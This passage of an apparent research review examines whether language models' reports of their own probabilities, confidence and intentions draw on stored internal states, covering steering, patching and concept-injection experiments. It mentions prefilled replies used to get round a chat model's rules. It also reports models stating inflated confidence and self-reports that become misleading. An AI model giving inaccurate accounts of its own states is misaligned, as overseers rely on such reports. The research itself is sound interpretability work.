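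A more controlled test kept the preceding text fixed and changed only the next token. The model computed a distribution with entropy H. Asvin G. and Lindsey then appended one token from that distribution, with surprisal S, and measured the entropy H′ of the following prediction. They repeated this with tokens from twenty ranks of the distribution, from the most likely downwards. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

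(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a · (S − H) ÷ H + β

The relative excess surprisal, (S − H) ÷ H, is the amount by which the token's surprisal exceeds the entropy, as a share of the entropy. For "Rhône", it is (2.30 − 1.07) ÷ 1.07, or about 1.15, so the word was a little more than twice as surprising as an average draw. If the software samples at a temperature of 1, the relative excess surprisal averages zero, and β is the average relative change in entropy from one prediction to the next.

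The slope a was similar for the base model on web text and the instruct model on both web text and chat. The intercept β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in a chat. The table applies the formula to the river example with an invented slope of 0.2 and an invented intercept of either 0 or −0.5.

| Appended token | Surprisal (nats) | Relative excess surprisal | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.5 |
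|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loire | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Seine | 1.20 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Rhône | 2.30 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.78 |

With the negative intercept, the model becomes more certain after any of the three rivers, but the increase is smallest after "Rhône". The intercept may have less to do with chat formatting than it seems, because all the chat measurements came from the first token of a reply, which often determines how the reply will go. The web passages had no such starting point.

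The slope doesn't prove that the network uses a surprisal signal either, because changing the token also changes the text. People write less predictable things after an unusual word, and a model that had learned this would show the same pattern without comparing the word with its earlier prediction.

### Steering surprisal and entropy

Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged. For each surprisal group, Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the activations in the first 40 layers towards the group's average, by half the distance between that average and the overall average. Steering towards high-surprisal groups raised the entropy of the model's output, and steering towards low-surprisal groups lowered it.

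Steering towards the averages for entropy had far less effect. Across groups ranging from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output entropy changed by 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. Steering along the surprisal directions over a similar range changed the output entropy by roughly the full width of that range.

This comparison is not fully direct, because the failed experiment steered the entropy of the prediction the model was about to make, not that of the distribution the incoming token came from. The experiment didn't steer a trace of the earlier distribution's entropy, so such a trace could still affect what the model does. The interventions also differed. For entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey used larger steps, at one and a half times the distance from the average, but in only 17 layers.

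The surprisal result shows that something along these directions affects the next prediction. That something may not be surprisal alone, because each average also contains other traits that surprising tokens share, such as being rare. The signal could also raise output entropy, making the model less certain about its next word, without being available for the model to report when a user asks for a probability.

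### What a surprise signal leaves out

If the signal at "Rhône" accurately encodes the word's surprisal and the report position can read it, the model would have enough information to answer the user's question, because a surprisal of 2.30 corresponds to a probability of *e* to the power −2.30, or 0.10. It would still need other information to answer a question about the Seine.

Even surprisal and entropy together don't determine the other probabilities. The two distributions below have the same entropy and give "Rhône" the same surprisal:

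| Next token | Original distribution | Loire and Seine exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Loire | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Seine | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Rhône | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Surprisal of "Rhône" (nats) | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A model that had stored only these two numbers would have to recompute or guess which river it had ranked first. If steering the original prediction changed the reported probability of "Rhône" but not of "Seine", the model might have stored only a surprise signal.

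The network could also produce a surprise signal without a retained trace, either by reading the candidates from the predicting position and checking where "Rhône" ranked among them, or by comparing the word directly with the request and working out that the Rhône is a less obvious French river than the Loire. The study doesn't establish which of these happens, and Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open how the surprisal representation affects the output.

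Because of the depth limit, a signal in layer 21 can use only about the first 20 of the 80 layers at the predicting position. At that depth, most predictions are still far from final. The network might combine a rough early list of candidates with a new assessment of the word, then refine the result in later layers.

The false trace for "Rhône" could help here if the experiment measured the surprise signal instead of the model's answer. If steering raises the word's probability to 0.55, a signal that comes from the earlier prediction should fall from 2.30 to 0.60 nats, provided the steering acts early enough for the change to reach layer 21. A freshly computed signal should stay at 2.30. This test would work even in a model that cannot state probabilities in words.

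### Other information about past and possible text

A model's activations at the end of a sentence can also contain summary information about earlier probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression to predict a sentence's average log probability per token (the negative of its average surprisal) from the activations at its last token. In six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the regression accounted for 51 to 68 percent of the variation in this average across new sentences.

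Such an average gives very little information about one word. If the probability of "Rhône" had been 0.55 instead of 0.10, its surprisal would have been 1.70 nats lower, but the average over a twelve-token sentence would have fallen by only 0.14. The regression may also rely on clues such as rare words or broken grammar, which the model could detect at the last position without any record of earlier predictions.

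Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, decoded something closer to the spread of alternatives. To measure how uncertain a model was about a question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. For the French river, most answers would fall into the Loire and Seine groups, with perhaps one Rhône. They then trained probes to tell high entropy from low using the activations from a single answer.

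The probes worked slightly better at the last token of the answer than at the last token before the answer. At the end of the answer, they scored a high-entropy question above a low-entropy one 70 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. So after a model has written "Rhône", its activations may still indicate that it could easily have named another river, though not which one.

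Some of this success came from recognising the type of question. One set contained many yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers, and recognising them was enough for a high score. To check for this, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer. Its measured entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages. The probe was therefore tracking more than the type of question. But the final position can also attend to the passage, so the model could have recomputed its uncertainty after answering.

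Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to decode a whole distribution, but over final answers rather than next tokens. At each token of a written solution to a maths problem, they substituted the likely alternatives, let the model finish the solution several times from each one, and recorded the answers. They then weighted the answers by the alternatives' probabilities to get the chance of each final answer from that point. This procedure can take millions of tokens for one solution, so a probe that decoded the same distribution from the activations would save a lot of computation.

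Their probe did this well for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten problems. Its KL divergence from the measured distribution was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for treating all answers as equally likely. A probe that used the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, on the same text reached 0.19, so another capable model could recover most of the information from the text. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations contain some information about how it is likely to continue, but Gemma is smaller and may have processed the solutions less well. The test was also easy because the training and test tokens came from the same solutions.

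Steering experiments by Zur and colleagues are consistent with this. In one problem, the correct answer was a 3 percent profit, but the model wrote the word "loss" partway through and ended with a 3 percent loss. The researchers could often steer it to the correct answer before that word, but almost never after it. Across the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached the correct answer without steering (both on a logarithmic scale).

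These measurements, like Pal and colleagues' predictions of later tokens from a single vector, mostly concern where the text could still go. The road-not-taken study includes one small backward step, because the distribution at each token includes solutions that replace that token, while the activations come from the token itself. But most tokens barely change the likely answer, so a probe can score well by predicting what will happen next. To test memory, researchers would have to focus on words like "loss" and check whether the activations just after them still reveal how likely a profit had been.

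Such a test would still need an intervention to show where the information came from. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a related case, in which a probe recovers valid continuations that a model did not use: the activations may encode general relations from which the alternatives follow, the model may have worked out the alternatives as it went along, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct them. Any of these could explain a probe that recovered "Seine, 0.30" from the position of "Rhône", because the request for a French river is still in the cache.

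## Confidence reports and the stored evaluation they read

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model reporting its confidence in an answer evaluates that answer only when asked or retrieves an evaluation it has already stored. These are the most thorough experiments on what a model draws on when it answers a question about itself.

### Three positions in one prompt

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first answered each question. A new prompt then gave it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. It had to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. Each label starts with a different token, so the researchers could read the rating from a single next-token distribution.

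Gemma answered 77.4 percent of the questions correctly, and its confidence ratings somewhat predicted which answers were correct. Their AUROC was 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer had a 71 percent chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ratings unrelated to correctness would score 0.5.

The experiments focus on three positions. The first, the predicting position, is the colon just before the answer. The second is the newline after the answer. It can attend to the question and the answer but not to the later request for a rating. The third, the report position, is the colon at the end of the prompt.

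The newline distinguishes the two accounts because nothing before it mentions a rating. If Gemma evaluates answers only when asked, there should be no evaluation at the newline for an experimenter to change.

### Where interventions change the rating

Kumaran and colleagues made a steering vector by taking the 25 correct answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, then computing the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this vector at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the report position, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the evaluation forms at the newline and reaches the report position later. Steering the token right after the newline had no effect.

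In the patching experiment, the researchers first replaced the answer's input vectors with averages from other questions. The ratings, which had all been high, fell to the lowest label. The researchers then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. The table compares the results with those of steering and mean ablation.

| Intervention | Measure | Predicting position | Newline after the answer | Next token (control) | Report position |
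|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | change in stated confidence | none | largest in layers 21–25 | none | largest in layers 30–35 |
| Patching a damaged run | share of lost confidence recovered | none | 24.3% at layer 25 | −1.4% | nearly all, in late layers |
| Mean ablation | share of ratings whose first token changed | no more than control | partial, peak at layer 25 | no effect | partial, rising after layer 30 |

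To test whether the newline holds only the content of the answer, which the model could evaluate later, the researchers swapped the newline's activations between questions. The direction of the change in the confidence rating depended on the donor, whereas if the newline held only content, any foreign activations should have disrupted the rating about equally. Activations from a poorly rated answer lowered the rating of a highly rated one, beyond the change caused by activations from another highly rated answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating. The effect peaked at layer 26.

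To trace how information reaches the confidence report, the researchers blocked attention between token positions in 12 consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of 500 ratings changed. The prompt asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with only a few tokens between the newline and the report position. Blocking attention from the report position to the newline changed about 21 percent of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the report position to the control token changed about 10 percent, as did blocking it to the entire question and answer. The report therefore seems to use information stored at the newline rather than a new evaluation of the answer. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20 percent of ratings, with the peak at layers 22 to 28, so the information appears to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the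 report.

### The predicting position and the rating

For a question like the one about "Rhône", the most important result is that steering, patching and mean ablation at the predicting position did not change the confidence rating, although the same interventions at the newline did on the same questions. If the model read its stated confidence from the distribution that produced the answer, changing the activations at the predicting position should have changed the rating. A probe at the predicting position explained about 20 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75 percent at the newline.

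The token probabilities themselves were poor predictors too. The researchers recorded them when Gemma first answered and used linear regression to predict the later ratings:

| Predictor | Variance in stated confidence explained |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the answer's first token | 7.0% |
| Average log probability of the answer's tokens | 8.4% |
| Lowest log probability in the answer | 10.1% |
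| Six such measures combined | 10.0% |
| Gemma's earlier rating of the same answer | 40% |

The regressions were scored on questions not used to fit them, so the combination could do slightly worse than its best component alone. Adding the newline's activations to all six measures explained another 38 percent.

The overlap was small, even though trivia questions should make the two quantities easy to confuse because most have only one right answer. Part of the gap is noise, since Gemma's own earlier rating explained only 40 percent of the variance. Part may come from wording, because a model that is certain of the answer might split its probability between "Rhône" and "the Rhône", and token probabilities would then understate how strongly it favours that answer. Grouping answers by meaning, as Kossen and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of whether the rating follows the model's distribution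 over answers.

Of the three null results at the predicting position, the one from mean ablation is the strongest evidence that the rating does not depend on the stored candidates. Mean ablation removes the question-specific information at that position and changes what the answer's tokens can read from there in higher layers. If the rating depended on the candidates, directly or through the answer, this should have caused some disruption. Patching provides little evidence, because a trace of the candidates may be of no use while the answer is still damaged. The steering vector was an average over many questions, so it could not make one particular answer look more probable, as the false trace for "Rhône" would.

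The best explanation of these results is that Gemma's confidence report is based on a stored evaluation formed after the answer, rather than on the distribution that generated the answer.

### Partial effects and backup routes

Restoring the newline recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence. A full recovery was unlikely because the answer was still damaged everywhere else, but the evaluation may also reach the report position by other routes. The ten-label prompt puts more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the report position. With that prompt, blocking the direct connection between the two had no effect, but blocking the newline's connections to all later tokens changed 20 percent of ratings. The evaluation can apparently reach the report position through the words of the instructions.

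Another comparison suggests that the instructions after the newline do more than pass the evaluation on. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70 percent of ratings changed. When only the newline could attend to it, 40 percent still changed, so tokens after the newline must normally get some information directly from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their blocking experiments rule out evaluation on request, but they tested this only at the report position. Some of the evaluation could happen at the instruction tokens, after the request for a rating. They describe retrieval of a stored evaluation as the dominant route, but not the only one.

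The newline also mattered when Gemma answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and it mattered in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The results were less consistent for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping the newline's activations changed its ratings, but ablating them did not. Probes could also predict the rating from the written reasoning, most accurately from its last token, so the report position probably had other copies of the evaluation to read.

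Backup copies could also hide a trace at the predicting position from ablation. If the answer's tokens had already copied the relevant information in lower layers, ablating the original in a higher layer would have no effect. At Magistral's newline, patching and swaps gave positive evidence where ablation had found none, but no intervention in these experiments has given such evidence for the predicting position.

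On multiple-choice questions, some of the evaluation may form before the model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four options. Activations just before the answer explained 39 percent of the variance in the confidence the model later stated, and the probability of the chosen option could not account for 27 of those 39 percentage points. In a version that let the model decline to answer, steering at the same position changed how often it declined.

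Here the options are already in the text, so the model can evaluate them before it chooses. The experiment did not test whether steering there changes the stated confidence, but it suggests that the timing of the evaluation depends on when the answer becomes available to read, and that the evaluation differs from the token probability even when it forms early.

### A supplied answer and a different question

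The researchers pasted Gemma's answer into a new prompt and had Gemma rate it there, rather than right after generating it. They reasoned that the same text gives the same activations at the newline whether the model writes the answer or reads it. That holds if everything before the newline is the same, but the rating instructions came before the question when Gemma first answered and after the answer in the second prompt. The predicting position in the second prompt therefore had a somewhat different distribution from the one that produced the answer.

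Gemma's reported evaluation thus came from rereading the answer. Under the causal theory of memory, the report may reflect a memory of that second reading, but not of the original prediction. Steering the model while it was first answering could have affected the rating only by changing the words of the answer. These experiments can't show what a model would report if the original stored state were still there and differed from the text.

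The wording of the request matters as much. The model was asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and if it already has an evaluation of the answer, it has little need for its earlier token probabilities. The same model might read other cache entries if a user asked how likely it was to write "Rhône", but *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* did not include such a question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that some Claude models refer to earlier predictions when they judge whether they intended to write a word.

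A stored evaluation could still interfere with a report about probability. It is available before the user asks anything, and a model that retrieves it for confidence ratings might also retrieve it when asked about probability.

### Using the evaluation to detect errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether the newline's evaluation also helps a model notice its mistakes. Its predictions came from a debate in neuroscience. On a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, this signal would be the token probabilities. On a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the answer after the choice and can disagree with it. Similarly, someone who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

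A first-order system could detect that its answer was probably wrong if, for example, its most probable answer had a probability of only 0.30, but it couldn't rank a different answer higher without new information. The study therefore overstates the case in claiming that such a system can't detect its own errors because greedy decoding always selects its most probable answer. The measurements support the second-order account better than this argument does.

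Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. A second prompt showed it each answer again and asked for a single letter, yes or no, for whether the answer was correct. It confirmed 98 percent of its correct answers, but also about 68 percent of its wrong ones. A third prompt asked for the answer it now believed to be right, and accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent.

The researchers then compared how well different signals predicted these verdicts. The average log probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.67, which rose to 0.83 when they added the stated confidence. The difference was clearest among wrong answers, where token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48) at predicting whether Gemma would notice the mistake, while stated confidence reached 0.74. A probe on the newline's activations reached 0.96, even though the newline comes before the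 request to check the answer.

Among wrong answers, the newline probe's score had almost no correlation (0.02) with the answer's average log probability. The part of the stored state that predicts the verdict is therefore clearly not a copy of the generating probabilities. The newline could still hold other information about token probabilities, since the researchers trained the probe to predict verdicts and it would miss any information that didn't help with that.

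For the interventions, the study measured error detection with a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(share of correct answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so d′ is 0 if the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often. On 1,000 questions, Gemma's d′ was 1.17. Damaging the answer lowered it to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss, and restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered all of it.

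Ablating the newline alone did not affect error detection. At layer 27, ablating the answer's last token reduced d′ to 0.82, and ablating both reduced it to 0.31. Both positions seem to carry the evaluation, and the newline is enough for most of the error detection but not necessary for it. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with about 70 percent recovery from the newline.

The error-detection study also tested answers that Gemma had not written. For 1,929 questions, another model invented wrong answers, and the prompt attributed them to "the candidate". Gemma confirmed 31 percent of the plausible answers, 11 percent of those related to the topic but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. On the same questions, it confirmed 59 percent of its own wrong answers. Its own mistakes may be the hardest to catch because the gaps in its knowledge that cause them also make them harder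 to check.

The model can therefore evaluate an answer it didn't generate. This includes a prefilled response, which wasn't sampled from the model's own distribution, so there is no sampling for the model to remember.

The newline's activations contain some information beyond a verdict on the chosen answer. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and these activations gave some indication of which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.61). Its stated confidence, token probabilities and the strength of its yes-or-no verdict together did no better than chance. In a separate task about whether one sentence follows from another, the newline's AUROC was 0.86. This information concerns whether the model can find a better answer, and it could exist without any record of how probable the alternatives were when the model first answered.

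### What the evaluation measures

The stored evaluation may not estimate whether the answer is correct, even if it is a judgement of the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. A later prompt asked them to choose between committing to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, and withholding it. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models.

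A threshold alone doesn't explain why the rating predicts the model's decision to give or withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If the rating were a rough estimate of correctness and the model withheld any answer rated below a threshold, the rating would predict the decision better because the decision would be based directly on it. Kumaran tested this explanation by using the probability of the chosen option as a measure of the evidence for the answer, and removing the part of the rating that this probability could explain. In the four models that did not reason in writing, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was at chance for correctness, at 0.49. The test depends on how well the option's probability measures the evidence.

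The stored state showed the same imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the position just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold the answer, although the model had not yet been told that it could. A probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar separation, found by another group, between signals for calibration and for stated confidence, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to Gemma.

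Stated confidence and token probability are therefore poor substitutes for each other. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that, even for the same answers, either one can look better depending on how researchers compare them.

The model also does further processing at the position where it reports its confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two models with 3 billion parameters that often stated high confidence in wrong answers. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, selected the cases where stated confidence then fell sharply, and looked for the parts of the network responsible for the difference. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, raised the stated confidence by acting at the last position of the prompt.

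On one set of questions, replacing the output of ten such components with averages reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 57 to 2 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 49 to 30 in Qwen2.5-3B. An inflated rating can therefore arise after retrieval, even if the stored evaluation is sound. When reporting on "Rhône", the model might likewise read 0.10 correctly from the cache and still state a higher number.

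## Whether reports change when the stored state is altered but the text is not

When someone inserts an odd word into a model's reply and the user asks whether the model meant to say it, the model usually calls the word a mistake. It could reach this answer by recomputing what it would have said, or by remembering what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests these two possibilities by changing the model's activations before the odd word while keeping the text the same.

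### A word the model did not choose

In this experiment, the user asked a Claude model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reply claimed or disowned the word.

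To give the model a false intention, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to its activations at every token of the sentence. The vector was the model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. It should therefore resemble the model's state when it is about to talk about bread.

In tests with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to say it had not intended the word when the injected vector matched that word. It sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The effect appeared only in a limited range of layers and peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed it most strongly. Several other Claude models showed smaller effects, but these are less certain because the comparison used each model's best result over many layers and injection strengths, and the best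 of many noisy results tends to be above zero by chance.

Vectors for other words did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just responding to a disturbance. The matching vector also failed to produce the effect when Lindsey added it to the user's follow-up question instead of the sentence, which suggests that activating the concept of bread isn't enough to make the model claim the word. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

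The controls are good evidence that Opus 4.1's answer depends on the state stored before the word. It is less clear whether the model finds a prediction there. In a related experiment, Lindsey used the same question and vectors but let the models answer freely, and they named the injected word or a related one at a rate well above the 10 percent expected by chance. A model could therefore arrive at "bread" again by recomputing its answer from the altered entries for the sentence, and then claim the word without having consulted any earlier intention.

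The effect of the injection layer doesn't show whether Opus 4.1 judges a word by deriving its answer again or by consulting a retained trace. An injection about two thirds of the way up the network worked best for making the model name the word, but it had no effect on whether the model disowned the word. If the model derived its answer again, the injection that most changed the answer should also have changed the judgement, provided enough layers remained. An injection at two thirds may have left too few, because naming a word takes little further processing, while deriving an answer and comparing it with the word on the page takes several layers. A comparison with a retained trace would also need those layers.

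Lindsey suggests that the comparison could happen in "concordance heads", attention heads whose query represents the word that appeared and whose key represents the word the model intended, and which respond when the two match. Such heads would be useful to a chat model because people often insert text into its responses to get around its rules. Lindsey also notes that the model could compute a word's likelihood at the word's own position, but favours the cached prediction because of the injection results. Those results would be stronger evidence for the cached prediction if the injection had covered only the predicting position.

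Injecting a concept into the input is risky because the model may take the concept to be part of the input. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the activations of models that process both images and text. When they added "pizza" at the positions that held a photograph of a zebra, Gemma-3-27B described pizzas in the photograph. Adding a vector for "bread" to the tokens of a sentence could likewise make the model treat the sentence as being about bread, even if it can still copy the sentence correctly.

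### Replacing the request after the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey used stored states from real prompts instead of an artificial vector. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct eight pairs of prompts, matched in length. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. They told the model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model had to answer the prompt, analyse its answer for signs that someone else had written the start, and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

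In all the runs below, the visible request did not specify a topic. The researchers replaced the cache entries for the user's tokens with entries from the prompt about haggis.

| Answer | Cache entries for the request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own, on a food it chose | original | not prefilled |
| the model's own, on a food it chose | from the haggis prompt | prefilled |
| begins with a supplied "Haggis is" | original | prefilled |
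| begins with a supplied "Haggis is" | from the haggis prompt | not prefilled |

The false alarm in the second row appeared for all eight topics, although the best time to replace the entries varied. Replacing them as soon as the model began to answer produced the false alarm for only five topics, possibly because such an early change also affects the rest of the answer, which may then drift towards haggis and remove the mismatch.

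The last two rows cover the five topics where the model reliably detected short supplied openings. With the original cache, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. With the replacement entries, that probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

The verdict also changed when Asvin G. and Lindsey made the replacement after the answer was complete, which left the answer's own cache entries unchanged. If the model had decided while answering whether the text was its own and stored that decision with the answer, the replacement would not have changed the verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it starts to analyse its answer.

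The researchers propose that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and later compares it with the answer. There is some evidence that the model has an intended topic. Across 50 replies to each open prompt, the instruct model's replies were concentrated on a single topic far more than the base model's were. When the opening of the reply was supplied, the instruct model's next-token entropy over the rest of the reply was also higher after the open prompt than after a prompt that named the opening's topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

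A simpler explanation is that the replacement makes the model read a different request, because the stored conversation now contains a request to describe haggis. Someone who knew nothing about the model's plans would suspect a problem if an essay on pizza followed that request, but not if the reply began with "Haggis is". If the model is checking whether the answer fits the request, we should therefore see both changes in the table, as well as the effect of a late replacement.

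This explanation also has to cover the detection before any replacement, since haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. The model might have flagged it because it would nearly always have chosen another food. But "Haggis is" is also an odd way to begin, because it reads like a reply to someone who has already mentioned haggis, and an outsider could notice this from the text.

The position of the replaced entries counts against the retained-trace account. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the marker that opens its turn. The replacement covered only the user's tokens, so the marker apparently kept its original entry, including any trace of the original prediction. If the model had based its verdict on that entry, replacing the user's entries after the reply shouldn't have changed the verdict. It did change, as expected if the model re-derived its prediction from the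 replaced entries. An intended topic stored at the user's tokens would also explain the result, but it would be hard to distinguish from the model's understanding of what the user wants.

Two further tests could help. In the first, researchers would put the request for haggis in the visible text, followed by the answer about pizza. If the model were as likely to call this answer prefilled as it was after the cache replacement, the replacement would have had no more effect than changing the question. In the second, they would take the replacement entries from another run of the open prompt, steered so that the model was about to choose haggis. The request would then be the same in both runs, so a change in the verdict would be better evidence of a stored intention.

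In the published examples, the model discusses its phrasing and tone before it gives a verdict, which complicates the result. The replaced entries could have influenced that discussion, and the model could have based its verdict on it, so the text is identical only up to the start of the analysis. The analysis may also give the wrong reasons, since the verdict changed when the phrasing of the answer had not. Detection is even harder to interpret without access to a model's internals, because it can rest on style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that style was the main influence on whether models flag a prefilled response as foreign.

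Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict uses the surprise signal they had found elsewhere in the same model. They computed the difference between what later positions would get from the original entries and from the replaced ones. The verdict stayed the same when they passed on only the part of this difference along the directions for surprisal and entropy, and the remaining part produced the full effect. The surprise signal is the closest thing to a stored probability that they found, so a model that correctly disowns an answer may not be using any estimate of how probable its words were.

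### A concept that remains only in the cache

*Latent Introspection* separates the altered state from the question more cleanly. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In the first turn of a fixed conversation, the user explains that a researcher can inject thoughts, and the model gives a short prewritten reply. While the software computed the cache for this turn, the researchers added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as "love" or "programming", in layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model's reply began with "The answer is", and they measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

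The text is the same with and without the injection, and the model wrote none of it. When the model processes the question, the injected concept is present only in the cache. If the probability of "yes" changes, the stored state must have caused the change.

The probability hardly changed at first, rising from 0.2 percent without an injection to 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document to the first turn that explained how later positions can read earlier states through the cache, based on Janus's argument, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

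The document probably didn't help by teaching the model how to read its cache. It helped about as much when the researchers falsely said they had changed the weights instead of the activations. When they asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model did well without a document and did best with meaningless filler text of the same length. The logit lens showed little sign of a "yes" in the middle of the network, but with the injection its probability approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. This suggests that training may have taught the model to deny having such states, and that the right context may weaken the denial. The researchers offer this as one of several hypotheses and did not test it.

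Other models responded differently to the same document. The table gives accuracy for the accurate description of the injection, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50 percent.

| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered "yes" on 97 percent of the trials without an injection. Its accuracy of 37.9 percent implies that it answered "yes" on only about 73 percent of the trials with an injection. The injection therefore shifted its answers in the wrong direction, making "yes" less likely when it was correct. The same document made Qwen's self-reports more accurate, but Llama's would mislead someone who relied on them.

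The researchers also tested whether Qwen-32B could tell which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked for a number. The right number depended on the order of the list, so a general tendency to produce words related to the concept would not have been enough. They measured success as mutual information, which is how much knowing the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the concept on average. Nine equally likely concepts give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The best result was 1.66 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely concepts.

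The average combines very different results for individual concepts. In that condition, the answers identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The average also comes from applying the logit lens to layer 62, and the information fell again before the output. With the accurate description of the injection, the explanatory document raised the information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

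### Disturbance or content

*Latent Introspection* and its critics disagree about what these answers reflect. An injection may disturb the model generally and make all its answers less certain. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models and compared the scores for "yes" and "no" directly, instead of counting answers. Injecting a concept tended to shrink the gap between the two scores. Confident "no" answers moved towards "yes", whether the question was about injected thoughts or the shape of the Earth. On average, answers to questions about injection moved no more than answers to factual questions. In several models, answers that should obviously be "yes" moved towards "no", which a simple bias towards "yes" can't explain.

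In a second test, each model was asked whether it detected a thought about a specific concept, such as oceans. The injected concept was either that one or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models answered "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched.

In a comment under the post, a member of the *Latent Introspection* team replied that the critic's steering was still active while the models read and answered the question, so it could affect the answer directly. In the team's own experiment, the steering was off by then. This reply answers the strongest version of the objection, but a disturbance can also persist in the cache after the steering is turned off.

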